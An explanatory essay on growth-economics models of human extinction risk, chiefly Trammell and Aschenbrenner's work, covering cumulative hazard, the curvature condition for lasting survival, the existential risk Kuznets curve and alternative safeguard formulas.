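# Can optimal spending on safety drive the risk of human extinction to zero?

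## Hazard, cumulative risk and the chance of lasting survival

Some technologies that make a society richer also give it new ways to destroy itself, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The society can give up some consumption for safety, for example by paying for disease surveillance or by banning a dangerous production method and going without the output. Growth economists have modelled how a society would best make this choice as it gets richer. They ask whether the yearly chance of extinction would then shrink towards zero or settle at some positive level. They also ask whether, if it does shrink towards zero, humanity has any chance of never destroying itself.

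Extinction can be certain even if the yearly risk falls towards zero, because a risk that shrinks too slowly adds up without limit over an endless future. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risk falls fast enough to keep that total finite.

### From yearly risk to survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per unit of time that an extinction-level catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. "Extinction-level" also covers any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The term comes from the statistics of lifetimes, where it applies to anything that can end. A person's hazard rises with age, while an atom's is constant, as Cook (2012) points out in *The Lindy effect*.

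Suppose δ is 0.1% a year and never changes. A society gets through one year with probability 0.999, through two years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and through a thousand years with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is about 37%. If the hazard changes from year to year, the same multiplication works with a different factor for each year. There is a shortcut, too. For small δ the factor 1 − δ is almost exactly e^(−δ), where e is about 2.718, and multiplying powers of e means adding up their exponents. So the probability of survival to date t, written S(t), depends only on the running total of the hazard:

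S(t) = e^(−area under the hazard curve from now to t)

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a growth-theory paper on this problem, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let t go to infinity. The total area under the hazard curve is then the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of lasting survival is e^(−X). Lasting survival means that humanity never suffers a human-caused extinction-level catastrophe.

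The chance of lasting survival, e^(−X), is above zero if X is finite, however large, and zero if X is infinite. An infinite area under the hazard curve stays infinite if you remove any early stretch, so even a million careful years don't raise the chance of lasting survival if the hazard afterwards still adds up without limit. If the area is finite, the part that lies ahead keeps shrinking, so a society that has come through the dangerous years can be increasingly confident about the rest.

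### Four curves that start at the same risk

The four hazard curves below all start at 0.1% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about that level in their simulation, to match a figure from Stern (2007). Nobody can measure this hazard directly, and 0.1% serves here only as a common starting point. Time t is measured in years from now.

| Hazard per year | Cumulative risk X | Survival to 1,000 years | Survival to 10,000 years | Lasting survival |
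|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.001 | infinite | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t: 1/(1000 + t) | infinite | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t²: 1000/(1000 + t)² | 1 | 61% | 40% | 37% |
| Falls exponentially: 0.001·e^(−0.004t) | 0.25 | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The constant curve rules out lasting survival because the same risk recurs every year forever. It also describes a society that stops developing when it already has dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) therefore give permanent stagnation a survival probability of zero in their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*.

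The 1/(1000 + t) curve is surprising because it makes extinction certain even though the hazard falls towards zero. The hazard halves in the first thousand years and is less than a tenth of its starting level after ten thousand. The area under the curve up to date t is the natural logarithm of (1000 + t)/1000, which grows very slowly but without limit. The chance of surviving to date t is exactly 1000/(1000 + t), so about one such society in a thousand would last a million years and about one in a million would last a billion.

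Squaring the denominator makes lasting survival possible. The area under 1000/(1000 + t)² up to date t is t/(1000 + t), which approaches 1 as t grows, so the probability of lasting survival is e^(−1), or 37%. The constant curve gives the same probability of surviving just a thousand years. Under the exponential curve, the total area is 0.001/0.004, or a quarter, and nearly all of it accumulates in the first few centuries.

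### Where the line runs

The 1/t case belongs to a family in which the hazard is c/t for some positive constant c, starting at a date t₀ above zero. The probability of surviving to date t is then (t₀/t)^c, so lifetimes follow a Pareto, or power-law, distribution. This probability goes to zero as t grows, whatever the value of c, so extinction is certain and a larger c only brings it sooner.

The expected lifetime behaves differently. It equals the area under the survival curve, which is infinite when c is 1 or less. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), Ord works through these distributions as part of a study of things whose remaining life seems to lengthen as they age. With c = 2, the expected total lifetime is twice the age already reached. With c = 1, the average is infinite, though half of all such things are gone by the time their age has doubled. The table's second curve shows why. Half of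 the societies on it perish within a thousand years, but the rare long-lived ones last so long that each tenfold stretch of time eventually adds about 2,300 years to the average, which therefore grows without limit. Expected lifetime is thus a poor substitute for the chance of lasting survival, because a society can have an infinite life expectancy and no chance of lasting.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that when the hazard falls as a power of time, t^(−κ), cumulative risk is finite only if κ is above 1. A hazard that falls as 1/t has κ equal to exactly 1, so its cumulative risk is infinite.

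Even when the hazard falls fast enough to make lasting survival possible, the chance of it may be small. The curve 0.001 × (1 + t/1000)^(−κ) again starts at 0.1% a year, and gives the table's second curve at κ = 1 and its third at κ = 2. The area under it is 1/(κ − 1) for κ > 1. The chance of lasting survival is therefore about 14% with κ = 1.5 and about 0.005% with κ = 1.1. A proof that survival has positive probability does not show how large that probability is, so readers of these models should want to see the number as well.

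The same threshold appears in a different setting. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an entity that has a fixed chance of dying in each period and protects itself by making copies, which die independently. They show that the entity can have a non-zero chance of surviving for ever if the number of copies grows only logarithmically with time. To see why, suppose each copy has a one-half chance of dying per period, and dead copies are replaced at the end of the period. If the entity adds one copy every time the elapsed time doubles, the chance that all the copies die in the same period falls like 1/t, and the entity is certain to die out eventually. If it adds two, that chance falls like 1/t², and the entity may survive for ever. Protection can therefore grow slowly, but it must keep growing, and the copies must not share a weakness.

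The finite-area test determines whether a society has any chance of surviving forever, but two risk curves with the same result can give very different chances of surviving any period that people plan for. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security*, discusses Ord's term "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Aird allows either a yearly risk that keeps trending downwards or one that is extremely low and roughly stable. Strictly, the stable version fails the test, and the downward trend passes only if it is steep enough. Yet a steady risk of one in ten million a year would still leave a 90% chance of surviving the next million years, which most people would accept as security. Similarly, the 1/t curve ends in certain extinction, but it gives a society about two thousand times the constant curve's chance of reaching the year 10,000.

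### A good record proves little

Over a short period the four curves are almost impossible to tell apart. The chance of surviving the first century is 90.5% on the constant curve, 90.9% on the 1/t curve, 91.3% on the 1/t² curve and 92.1% on the exponential curve. A century of survival is therefore hardly any evidence about which curve applies, even though the chance of lasting survival is 0 on the constant curve and 78% on the exponential one. Someone who starts out evenly split between those two, and then sees humanity survive a hundred years, should raise their probability for the exponential curve to about 50.4%. A thousand years of survival would raise it to 68%.

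Ord describes how the estimated hazard can fall even when the true hazard does not. Suppose the true hazard is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to have any value from zero up to some maximum. Each year of survival is evidence against the higher values, so the best estimate falls over time, and in the long run it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time survived. Growth models concern the true hazard and how spending changes it, so a falling estimate cannot by itself confirm that spending is working.

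### What "forever" leaves out

"Lasting survival" in these models means escaping human-caused catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risk out of the hazard curve, and they acknowledge that a civilisation that survives in their sense will eventually succumb to a natural catastrophe.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is likely below 1 in 870,000. It uses the survival formula to infer the hazard from how long humans have already survived. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, and a natural hazard above 1 in 870,000 per year would make the probability of surviving that long less than one in ten. Applying the same threshold to only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* gives an upper bound of 1 in 87,000 per year. Lowering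 the threshold to one in a million raises that bound to 1 in 14,000.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower. They assume that natural dangers are no worse for people now than they were for their ancestors. They could also be biased, because only a lineage that has survived, perhaps by luck, can measure how long it has lasted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias, and in their simplest model correcting for it changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes severe if the time observers need to evolve is very long and always fixed, or nearly fixed, though they find the fixed-time case implausible. The bounds do not cover risks that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear war, for which there is no comparable record.

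Adding a natural risk of 1 in 870,000 a year would lower the chance of surviving 10,000 years on the exponential curve from about 78% to 77%. The starting hazard in the table is about 870 times this natural risk.

### Discounting, curvature and elasticity

Natural risk can still enter the models through the discount rate. In the models, a planner, or single decision-maker, chooses safety spending to maximise expected well-being over time, giving less weight to well-being the later it comes. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. Someone who would put off a toothache for a year if it then hurt 2% more, but not if it hurt 3% more, has a ρ between 2% and 3%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let ρ stand for impatience, unavoidable natural risk, or both.

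Ord notes that economists also discount because people will be richer later and because they may not be around. This model accounts for both outside ρ, with growing wealth entering through the value of consumption and the chance of a human-caused catastrophe through S(t). With ρ at 2%, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, well-being a century away counts for about 14% as much as well-being today, and well-being a thousand years away for about two billionths as much. A planner with this discount rate barely cares about the far future, so if the resulting policy gives humanity a chance of lasting survival, it does so as a by-product.

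The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), an extra $1,000 does half as much good for someone who spends $40,000 a year as for someone who spends $20,000. If γ is 2, it does a quarter as much.

At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a maximum. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their simulation, as a central estimate from macroeconomics. They set well-being to zero at the level of consumption where life is no better than death. At γ = 1.5, a person who consumes four times that level already has half the maximum well-being, and a person who consumes a hundred times that level has 90%. When deciding how much to spend on safety, the planner weighs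 the little well-being that people this rich would gain from more consumption against the nearly maximal well-being they would lose in a catastrophe.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. In the model, the hazard has an elasticity of α with respect to the technology level, which is the most that society could consume if it spent nothing on safety, and β with respect to the consumption share, which is the fraction of that maximum people actually consume. The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2, values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose partly to make the picture clear. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard if the consumption share stays fixed. At a given technology level, cutting the share from 100% to 90% lowers the hazard by 19%, and halving the share lowers it by 75%. Because β is constant, society can bring the hazard arbitrarily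 close to zero by consuming a small enough share, which would not be possible if there were some risk that no amount of spending could remove.

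## How optimal spending moves the hazard as society grows richer

Even if a society can push the hazard as close to zero as it likes, it has to decide how close is worth paying for. Trammell and Aschenbrenner solve this problem for a planner who values both consumption and survival. They find that growing wealth can lead the planner to buy enough safety to make lasting survival possible, but only if the curvature of utility, γ, is above 1. Their paper has changed a good deal since its first draft, and the model and numbers here come from the December 2024 version.

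### The planner's rule

Technology sets the most that society could consume, A. People actually consume C = A·x, and the planner picks the consumption share x anywhere between 0 and 1. Technology grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does, so the planner never decides what to invent, only how much of the resulting wealth to give up for safety. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the danger.

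Trammell and Aschenbrenner take α to be positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if the consumption share stays the same. This concedes much to pessimists, who think that technology has raised the hazard so far and would keep raising it without a change in policy. They also take β to be above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns. With β = 2, cutting the consumption share from 100% to 90% removes 19% of the hazard society would face if it spent nothing on safety. Cutting the share from 20% to 10% removes only 3% of that hazard and halves consumption.

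Trammell and Aschenbrenner also need β to be above α. Since x is C/A, the hazard can be written as δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β, which is δ̄·C²/A when α = 1 and β = 2. With β above α, the hazard would fall as technology advanced if society held consumption fixed and put all new wealth into safety. If β is equal to or below α, the hazard could fall to zero only if consumption did too, which they count as another way of destroying civilisation.

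A person who consumes C has well-being of

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

or log C if γ is exactly 1. The unit of consumption is the level at which life is no better than death, so u(1) = 0. An extra unit of consumption adds C^(−γ) to well-being. The value of the future, v, is the expected discounted well-being that still lies ahead, and a catastrophe now would destroy all of it.

Now suppose the planner considers letting people consume 1% more this year. They would get C/100 extra units, each worth C^(−γ), so their well-being would rise by C^(1−γ)/100. The hazard would rise by β per cent, which is βδ/100, and each unit of hazard costs v. The expected damage is therefore βδv/100. If the gain is larger than the damage, people should consume more, and if it is smaller, they should consume less. At the best choice the two are equal:

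C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

This equation holds whenever the planner spends anything on safety. Rearranged as δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv), it gives the hazard that the planner will tolerate. Whether that hazard falls to zero depends on how C^(1−γ) and v change as people grow richer.

### An economy that never changes

Suppose first that technology stays at one level forever. The hazard depends only on the current technology level and the current consumption share, so this year's spending has no effect on next year's hazard. A society that survives this year therefore faces the same problem next year, with the same wealth and dangers. The planner makes the same choice every year, and the hazard stays constant.

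That hazard is never zero, because the planner would have to set x to zero and leave people with nothing to consume. Long before that point, extra safety would be worth less than the consumption given up for it. With consumption and the hazard both constant, the value of the future is u(C)/(ρ + δ), because discounting and the chance of catastrophe reduce the value of later well-being in the same way. Substituting this expression into the planner's rule gives one equation for the hazard, which can be solved for any technology level.

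The paper's simulation uses ρ = 2%, γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and δ̄ = 0.00012. Today's technology level is about 9, which means people could consume about nine times the level at which life is no better than death. If technology stopped there, the planner would spend nothing on safety and accept a hazard of about 0.11% a year forever. A society that stopped at a technology level of 100 would give up 69% of its potential consumption for safety, but its hazard would still be about 0.12% a year because its technology is so much more dangerous. At a level of 10,000, it would give up 98% and face a hazard of about 0.04% a year.

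The last of these societies is far richer and more careful than ours, yet it would have less than a 2% chance of surviving 10,000 years and no chance of surviving indefinitely. For the hazard to vanish, something has to grow or accumulate, because even a large safety budget isn't enough if the same risk comes back every year. In this model, only technology and the wealth it brings grow, though safeguards or knowledge might accumulate in a more detailed one.

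### Three outcomes when wealth grows

When technology grows at rate g, consumption rises in the long run for every value of γ, although the planner gives up a growing share of what people could consume. The cases differ in how the value of the future changes as consumption rises. The examples below use ρ = g = 2%, α = 1 and β = 2.

With γ = 0.5, the left side of the planner's rule is the square root of consumption, √C. A 1% rise in consumption adds more to well-being the richer people already are, so the cost of safety keeps rising. The value of the future rises too. For rich people well-being is close to 2√C, and v is that amount divided by the discount rate plus the hazard minus the rate at which well-being grows. Consumption grows at 1% a year on this path, so well-being grows at 0.5%, and the rule becomes

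√C = 2 · δ · 2√C/(0.015 + δ)

The √C cancels, leaving 0.015 + δ = 4δ, so the hazard δ is 0.005, or 0.5% a year, however rich society becomes. Each year new technology raises the hazard by 2%, and the planner cuts the consumption share by 1%, which lowers the hazard by 2%. The planner therefore spends more and more on safety just to keep the hazard constant. A society at this hazard has a 61% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand years.

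More patience lowers the level at which the hazard settles, but that level is still above zero. With ρ at 1%, it is about 0.17% a year. In this example ρ must be above 0.5%, because otherwise the value of the future would be infinite and no best policy would exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth can shorten a society's expected life when γ is below 1. A society that stopped developing with a hazard of 0.1% a year would last a thousand years on average, but one that grew until its hazard settled at 0.5% would then last only another two hundred years on average.

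With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the left side of the rule equals 1 at every level of wealth, so the hazard is 1/(βv). Consumption again grows at 1% a year in the long run, so its logarithm rises by 0.01 a year and v rises by about 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 a year. After a long time t, v is roughly t/2 and the hazard is roughly 1/t.

This hazard falls so slowly that extinction is still certain. For other parameter values, the hazard approaches c/t, where c = ρ/((β − α)g). Halving the planner's discount rate would halve the hazard at every late date, and faster economic growth would also lower it. Neither would make lasting survival possible, because both change only c, and the hazard would still fall in proportion to 1/t.

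When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, and so does the value of the future, v. At γ = 1.5, well-being cannot exceed 2, and with a 2% discount rate v cannot exceed 100. The left side of the rule is 1/√C, which falls towards zero as people get richer. Since v is nearly constant, the hazard must fall in proportion to 1/√C.

By the hazard formula, the hazard is proportional to C²/A. It is also proportional to 1/√C, so C^2.5 must grow at the same rate as A. Since A grows at 2% a year, consumption grows at 2%/2.5, or 0.8% a year, and the hazard falls at half that rate, 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 173 years. At any late date, the cumulative risk still ahead is therefore finite, at about 250 times that year's hazard, so survival is possible.

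| Curvature γ | Value of the future v | Consumption | Consumption share | Hazard | Lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | grows 0.5% a year | grows 1% a year | falls 1% a year | settles at 0.5% a year | impossible |
| 1 | rises by about 0.5 a year | grows 1% a year | falls 1% a year | falls like 1/t | impossible |
| 1.5 | approaches 100 | grows 0.8% a year | falls 1.2% a year | falls 0.4% a year | possible |

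The hazard falls at γ = 1.5 because people who already have plenty lose very little when they give up some consumption, while they would lose almost as much in a catastrophe as they ever could. The table suggests that the rising value of the future, v, is not the reason the planner makes society safe. In the long run, v grows fastest in the case where the hazard never vanishes and stops growing in the case where survival is possible.

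The cases also differ in how many years' consumption a year of life is worth. In the model this ratio is u(C) divided by C^(1−γ). At γ = 0.5 it never exceeds 2, which limits how much people will pay for safety relative to their consumption. At γ = 1 the ratio is log C, which has no limit but rises slowly. At γ = 1.5 it is 2(√C − 1), which rises much faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Klenow and colleagues that the ratio was about 5 in the United States in 2019, which is too high for this utility function with γ = 0.5.

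The general result is that lasting survival has a positive probability if γ is above 1 and zero probability otherwise. The discount rate does not enter this condition, and neither does the rate of growth, as long as growth stays exponential. For γ above 1 the hazard eventually falls at the rate

(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) · g

This rate is small when γ is only just above 1, so lasting survival is then possible but unlikely. In the example, the rate is about 0.1% a year at γ = 1.1 and about 0.7% a year at γ = 2. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and declined at its long-run rate, the chance of lasting survival would be about 35% at γ = 1.1, 78% at γ = 1.5 and 86% at γ = 2.

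### Why the hazard rises first

The planner's rule assumes that society spends something on safety. A poor society may prefer to spend nothing. The consumption share cannot go above 1, and if the gain from consumption still exceeds the damage when x is 1, the planner leaves it there. This happens as long as

A^(1−γ) > β · δ̄ · A^α · v

With γ = 1.5 and α = 1, the left side falls like 1/√A as technology advances. The right side rises because technology gets more dangerous and because v, the value of the future, rises. In this model v always rises, since a richer society could copy the hazard path of a poorer one and consume more along the way. So the two sides meet at a single date, and the planner cuts the consumption share from then on.

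Before that date the hazard grows at a rate of α times g. In the example this is 2% a year, which doubles the hazard every 35 years. If technology suddenly doubled for a short time before that date, the hazard would double too. After that date, the same doubling would lead the planner to cut the consumption share so far that the hazard fell by about 13%.

The hazard therefore rises and then falls as society gets richer. Economists call an upside-down U like this a "Kuznets curve", most often when pollution rises with income and later declines, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs the "existential risk Kuznets curve". It gives an economic reason to think that humanity is in a "time of perils", a single dangerous period that it will either come through or not survive. People in such a period have technology that could destroy them but are not yet rich enough to want to pay much for protection.

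On the environmental version of the curve, any fall in pollution is an improvement, however slow. Lasting survival, though, depends on how fast the extinction hazard falls. With γ = 1, the hazard rises at first and eventually falls, but not fast enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner took much of the structure from that environmental work. Their hazard formula closely resembles the one for environmental damage in Nancy Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998). In Stokey's model, too, damage rises exponentially while society does nothing about it, then falls sharply once action becomes worthwhile. Stokey studies the path that policy takes, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a similar path to calculate the probability of an event that can happen only once.

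The sharp turn is also the least realistic part of the model. It implies that the hazard rises only while society sacrifices nothing for safety, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit is unappealing. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the relevant sacrifice, since it leaves out forgone consumption and spending that also serves other purposes. The turn is sharp because the first bit of safety spending has only a limited effect in their formula. If it were extremely effective, the planner would start spending while the hazard was still rising, and the curve would have a rounded top, but the long-run rates would stay the same.

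### The simulation

The December 2024 simulation puts dates on this curve. It uses γ = 1.5 and the other values above, with a starting technology level of 2. Year 0 can be read as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 as the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the starting level so that a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption. This ratio is a little below the American estimate of 5 because their planner sets policy for every country advanced enough to deploy such dangerous technology.

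The hazard starts at about 0.02% a year and has reached about 0.11% by the present. The planner still spends nothing on safety, because a 1% rise in consumption does roughly twice as much good as harm. Spending on safety begins around year 100, when the hazard is just under 0.18%. The hazard then falls slowly, taking about a century to return to today's level.

The probability of lasting survival from the present onwards is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. Only about 0.035 of this comes between the present (year 75) and the peak (year 100). More than nine-tenths of the risk therefore comes during the hazard's long decline, after society has started to pay for safety. By comparison, the 75 years up to the present carried a total risk of about 4%.

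This also means that moving along the curve a little faster makes only a small difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden leap in technology today that put society ten years ahead would raise the chance of lasting survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because society would skip ten years of hazard at a little over 0.1% a year.

The planner eventually gives up most potential consumption. By year 400, the formulas imply that people would consume only about 2.5% of what they could, with the rest spent on safety measures or lost to bans and restrictions. They would still consume about 17 times as much as people do today. The hazard would then be about 0.045% a year, less than half of today's level. A real society might not limit its consumption this much, and the 65% figure depends on it doing so.

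The 65% also depends on the parameter values, some of which Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose to make the rise and fall easy to see on a graph. The 65% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

An error in the discount rate would matter more than an error in how dangerous technology is. If technology were twice as dangerous at every level, the planner would respond by spending more on safety, so the hazard at late dates would be only about 15% higher. Doubling the discount rate would halve the value the planner places on the future and raise the hazard at late dates by about 74%, although the hazard would still eventually decline at 0.4% a year.

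### Changes between versions

Aschenbrenner first described this curve, a "Kuznets-style inverted U-shape" for existential risk, in a solo draft of September 2019. In that draft's model, society also chose how to divide its research between consumption and safety. A working paper followed in 2020, and in 2024 Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced it with the current, simpler model, in which technology grows on its own and the planner chooses only the consumption share.

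In a version of 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still include the Kuznets curve as one of two ways technological development can indirectly lower risk, along with bringing technological solutions sooner. They now mainly ask which growth rate minimises risk, and they conclude that it is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business-newsletter article, quotes the body of that version as saying that the risk-minimising rate stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk. This fits the earlier finding that permanent stagnation rules out lasting survival.

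*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, which it dates to 2026, for the distinction between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with progress. The condition on γ and the 65% figure do not appear in the December 2025 abstract, so both should be dated December 2024.

The change of model in 2024 is relevant to an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad. According to the forum post *Summary*, which describes his paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad thought the 2020 model was the best argument for a time of perils but did not accept it. The model treated consumption as the source of existential risk, but he thinks the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If consumption isn't the source, a society that becomes willing to consume less may not become any safer.

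Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model withstands this criticism. They now let technology raise the hazard directly, at any given consumption share x. But the formula multiplies that danger by x^β, so a large enough cut in consumption can offset the danger of any technology. Thorstad's criticism would apply again if some of the danger remained no matter how much consumption society gave up. Public instructions for making a pathogen might be an example, if no affordable defence could stop everyone who might use them.

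## How the result changes with the way the hazard responds to spending

In the formula δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β, a 1% cut in consumption always lowers the hazard by β per cent, whether people are giving up 5% of what they could consume or 99%. The condition that γ must be above 1 depends on this constant response, which real safeguards may not have. If a given percentage cut in risk takes a shrinking share of people's consumption as they get richer, lasting survival can be possible even with γ at or below 1. If part of the hazard does not respond to spending, no value of γ is high enough for lasting survival.

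### A rule for any response

With constant elasticity, the planner's rule is C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v. Other hazard formulas give C^(1−γ) = η·δ·v, where η is the percentage by which the hazard falls when people consume 1% less at the current technology level. Unlike β, this elasticity may change as society grows richer.

It helps to measure the value of the future in consumption. Dividing v by C^(1−γ) gives the number of years of current consumption that the whole future is worth to the planner. If we call this number w, the rule becomes

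δ = 1/(η·w)

For example, suppose the future is worth 200 years of consumption and a 1% cut in consumption lowers the hazard by 2%. The planner then tolerates a hazard of 1/400, or 0.25% a year. At that level, a further 1% cut would lower the hazard by 0.005 percentage points. That reduction is worth 1% of a year's consumption, which equals the cost of the cut.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) derives an equivalent equation for a one-time risk of extinction from artificial intelligence. It also multiplies how responsive the risk is to spending, the size of the risk and the value of life in years of consumption. For an average American's own remaining life, Jones puts that value at about 180 years, or $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000.

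As long as consumption keeps growing exponentially, w settles at a constant in the long run if γ is below 1, rises linearly if γ is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if γ is above 1.

The safeguards determine how η changes. When η is constant, the hazard can fall only if w rises, and the outcome depends on γ. If η also rises, a lower γ may be enough.

In the long run, only the response at very high levels of safety spending matters, so making the first bit of safety spending extremely effective left the long-run rates unchanged. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for this case, this change only multiplies the old hazard by a constant, 0.6 in their example, at very low consumption shares. Under the planner's rule, the planner would take most of that gain as extra consumption, and the hazard at late dates would be only about 10% lower than before. A society that gives up a few per cent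 of its consumption for safety therefore learns little about how the hazard responds to very high safety spending, which determines whether the society can survive in the long run.

The examples below again use ρ = g = 2%, with γ at 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

### When extra wealth cannot offset extra danger

The results so far assume that β is greater than α, so a society that froze its consumption and put all new wealth into safety would see the hazard fall. If β is less than or equal to α, freezing consumption would not lower the hazard, and only a fall in consumption to zero would eliminate it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a catastrophe is then certain on any path worth having.

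When β equals α, the hazard formula reduces to δ̄·C^β, so technology drops out and the hazard depends on consumption alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give δ = A·x as an example and show that lasting survival is impossible in it when γ is above 1. Their paper does not work out the level at which the hazard settles, but a short calculation gives it. Keep the simulation's values, except that β is now 1, so that δ = 0.00012·C. The hazard today is still about 0.11% a year. Once technology no longer limits consumption, the planner faces the same problem every year, and the best constant level of consumption is the one that maximises

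u(C)/(0.02 + 0.00012·C)

With γ = 1.5, this level is about 24, or 2.7 times what people consume today. Society would reach it in about fifty years. Consumption would then stop growing, and the hazard would stay at 0.29% a year however advanced technology became. The chance of surviving a thousand years at that hazard is about 5%. The planner would have to leave all further technological progress unused, so it would be worthless to this society.

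For γ above 1, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove a more general result for a broad class of hazard formulas in which the hazard reaches zero only if consumption does. If the planner's best policy lets consumption grow without limit, the hazard must fall towards zero, for the same reason as under constant elasticity. Otherwise, under mild further conditions, the hazard does not vanish. In the model with β equal to α, the risk persists when consumption stops growing.

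When β is below α, the hazard rises with technology even if consumption stays constant. The planner could hold the hazard steady by making people poorer every year, but another calculation, also not in the paper, suggests that this would not be the best policy. As the hazard rises, the expected future becomes so short that v is close to u(C)/δ, and the planner's rule approaches C^(1−γ) = β·u(C). With γ = 1.5 and β = 2, the solution is C = 1.56. Consumption falls towards about one and a half times the level at which life is no better than death, and the hazard rises without limit. The planner does not cut consumption further because the future this would protect is very unlikely to arrive.

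Whether β is below α depends partly on whether bans work. If a society can refuse to use a new technology, keep its old level of consumption and be as safe as it was before the invention, then β is at least α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume throughout their general results that a society can do this. The assumption fails for discoveries that are dangerous even when almost nobody uses them.

Even a ban that works perfectly is not enough to raise β above α, since it only restores the earlier hazard. New technology and the wealth it brings must also make the old dangers cheaper to control. Aschenbrenner similarly warned in the abstract of his solo draft that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with scale and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

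### Safeguards for each unit of consumption

The constant-elasticity formula is convenient, but real safeguards need not follow it, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner build a second hazard formula from a simple account of how safeguards work. Each unit of consumption carries a small risk of setting off a catastrophe, and society can attach safeguards to it. Each safeguard uses up one unit of potential consumption and has a fixed probability of failing. A catastrophe happens only if every safeguard on the same unit fails, so each additional safeguard multiplies the risk by the same factor.

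If people consume a share x of what they could, the remaining share 1 − x pays for (1 − x)/x safeguards per unit consumed. The hazard is

δ = δ̄·A·x·e^(−b(1−x)/x)

where b measures how reliable a safeguard is. If each safeguard fails half the time, b is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

If this society consumes half of what it could, it has half as many dangerous units, each with one safeguard, so its hazard is a quarter of what it would be without safety spending. The constant-elasticity formula with β = 2 also gives a quarter. If the society consumes only a tenth of what it could, each unit has nine safeguards and the hazard falls to about 1/5,000 of its level without safety spending, compared with 1/100 under constant elasticity. Society can put more safeguards on each remaining unit as the consumption share falls.

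The elasticity η in the rule is 1 + b/x, which grows without limit as the consumption share x falls toward zero. With b = 0.69 and a consumption share of 50%, a further 1% cut in consumption lowers the hazard by about 2.4%. At a share of 1%, the same proportional cut lowers it by about 70%, using the linear approximation for small changes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that when γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls at the rate g(γ − 1). At γ = 1.5 this is 1% a year, compared with 0.4% under constant elasticity. This follows from the planner's rule. The consumption share now falls only in proportion to 1/t, so consumption grows at almost the full 2% a year. So w grows at 1% a year, and the hazard falls at the same rate, since the slower rise in η doesn't affect the long-run rate. Because the number of dangerous units grows by 2% a year, the safeguards must cut the risk per unit by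 3% a year for the hazard to fall by 1%. If each safeguard fails half the time, society has to add one per unit about every 23 years.

Their paper does not cover γ at or below 1 in this model, but the same rule applies to those cases. The results that follow are not in the paper.

Take γ = 1 first. If the hazard falls more slowly than exponentially, the safeguards need only offset the growth in consumption, so b/x must rise by about 0.02 a year. After a long time t, η is therefore about 0.02t. With consumption growing at close to 2% a year and a discount rate of 2%, w is about t. The hazard is then

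δ ≈ 1/(0.02t · t) = 50/t²

or, for other parameter values, ρ/(g²t²). The area under this curve is finite, so lasting survival is possible with logarithmic utility. After a thousand years the hazard would be about 0.005% a year, and the total risk still to come would be about 5%.

Now take γ = 0.5. The elasticity η is again about 0.02t, but w settles at a constant. With consumption growing at 2% a year, well-being grows at 1%, and the future is worth about 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years of consumption. The hazard is therefore about 1/(0.02t × 200), or 0.25/t. In general it is

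δ ≈ (1 − γ)(ρ − (1 − γ)g)/(g·t)

provided that ρ is above (1 − γ)g, since otherwise the value of the future would be infinite. Extinction is certain again, because the hazard falls only like 1/t.

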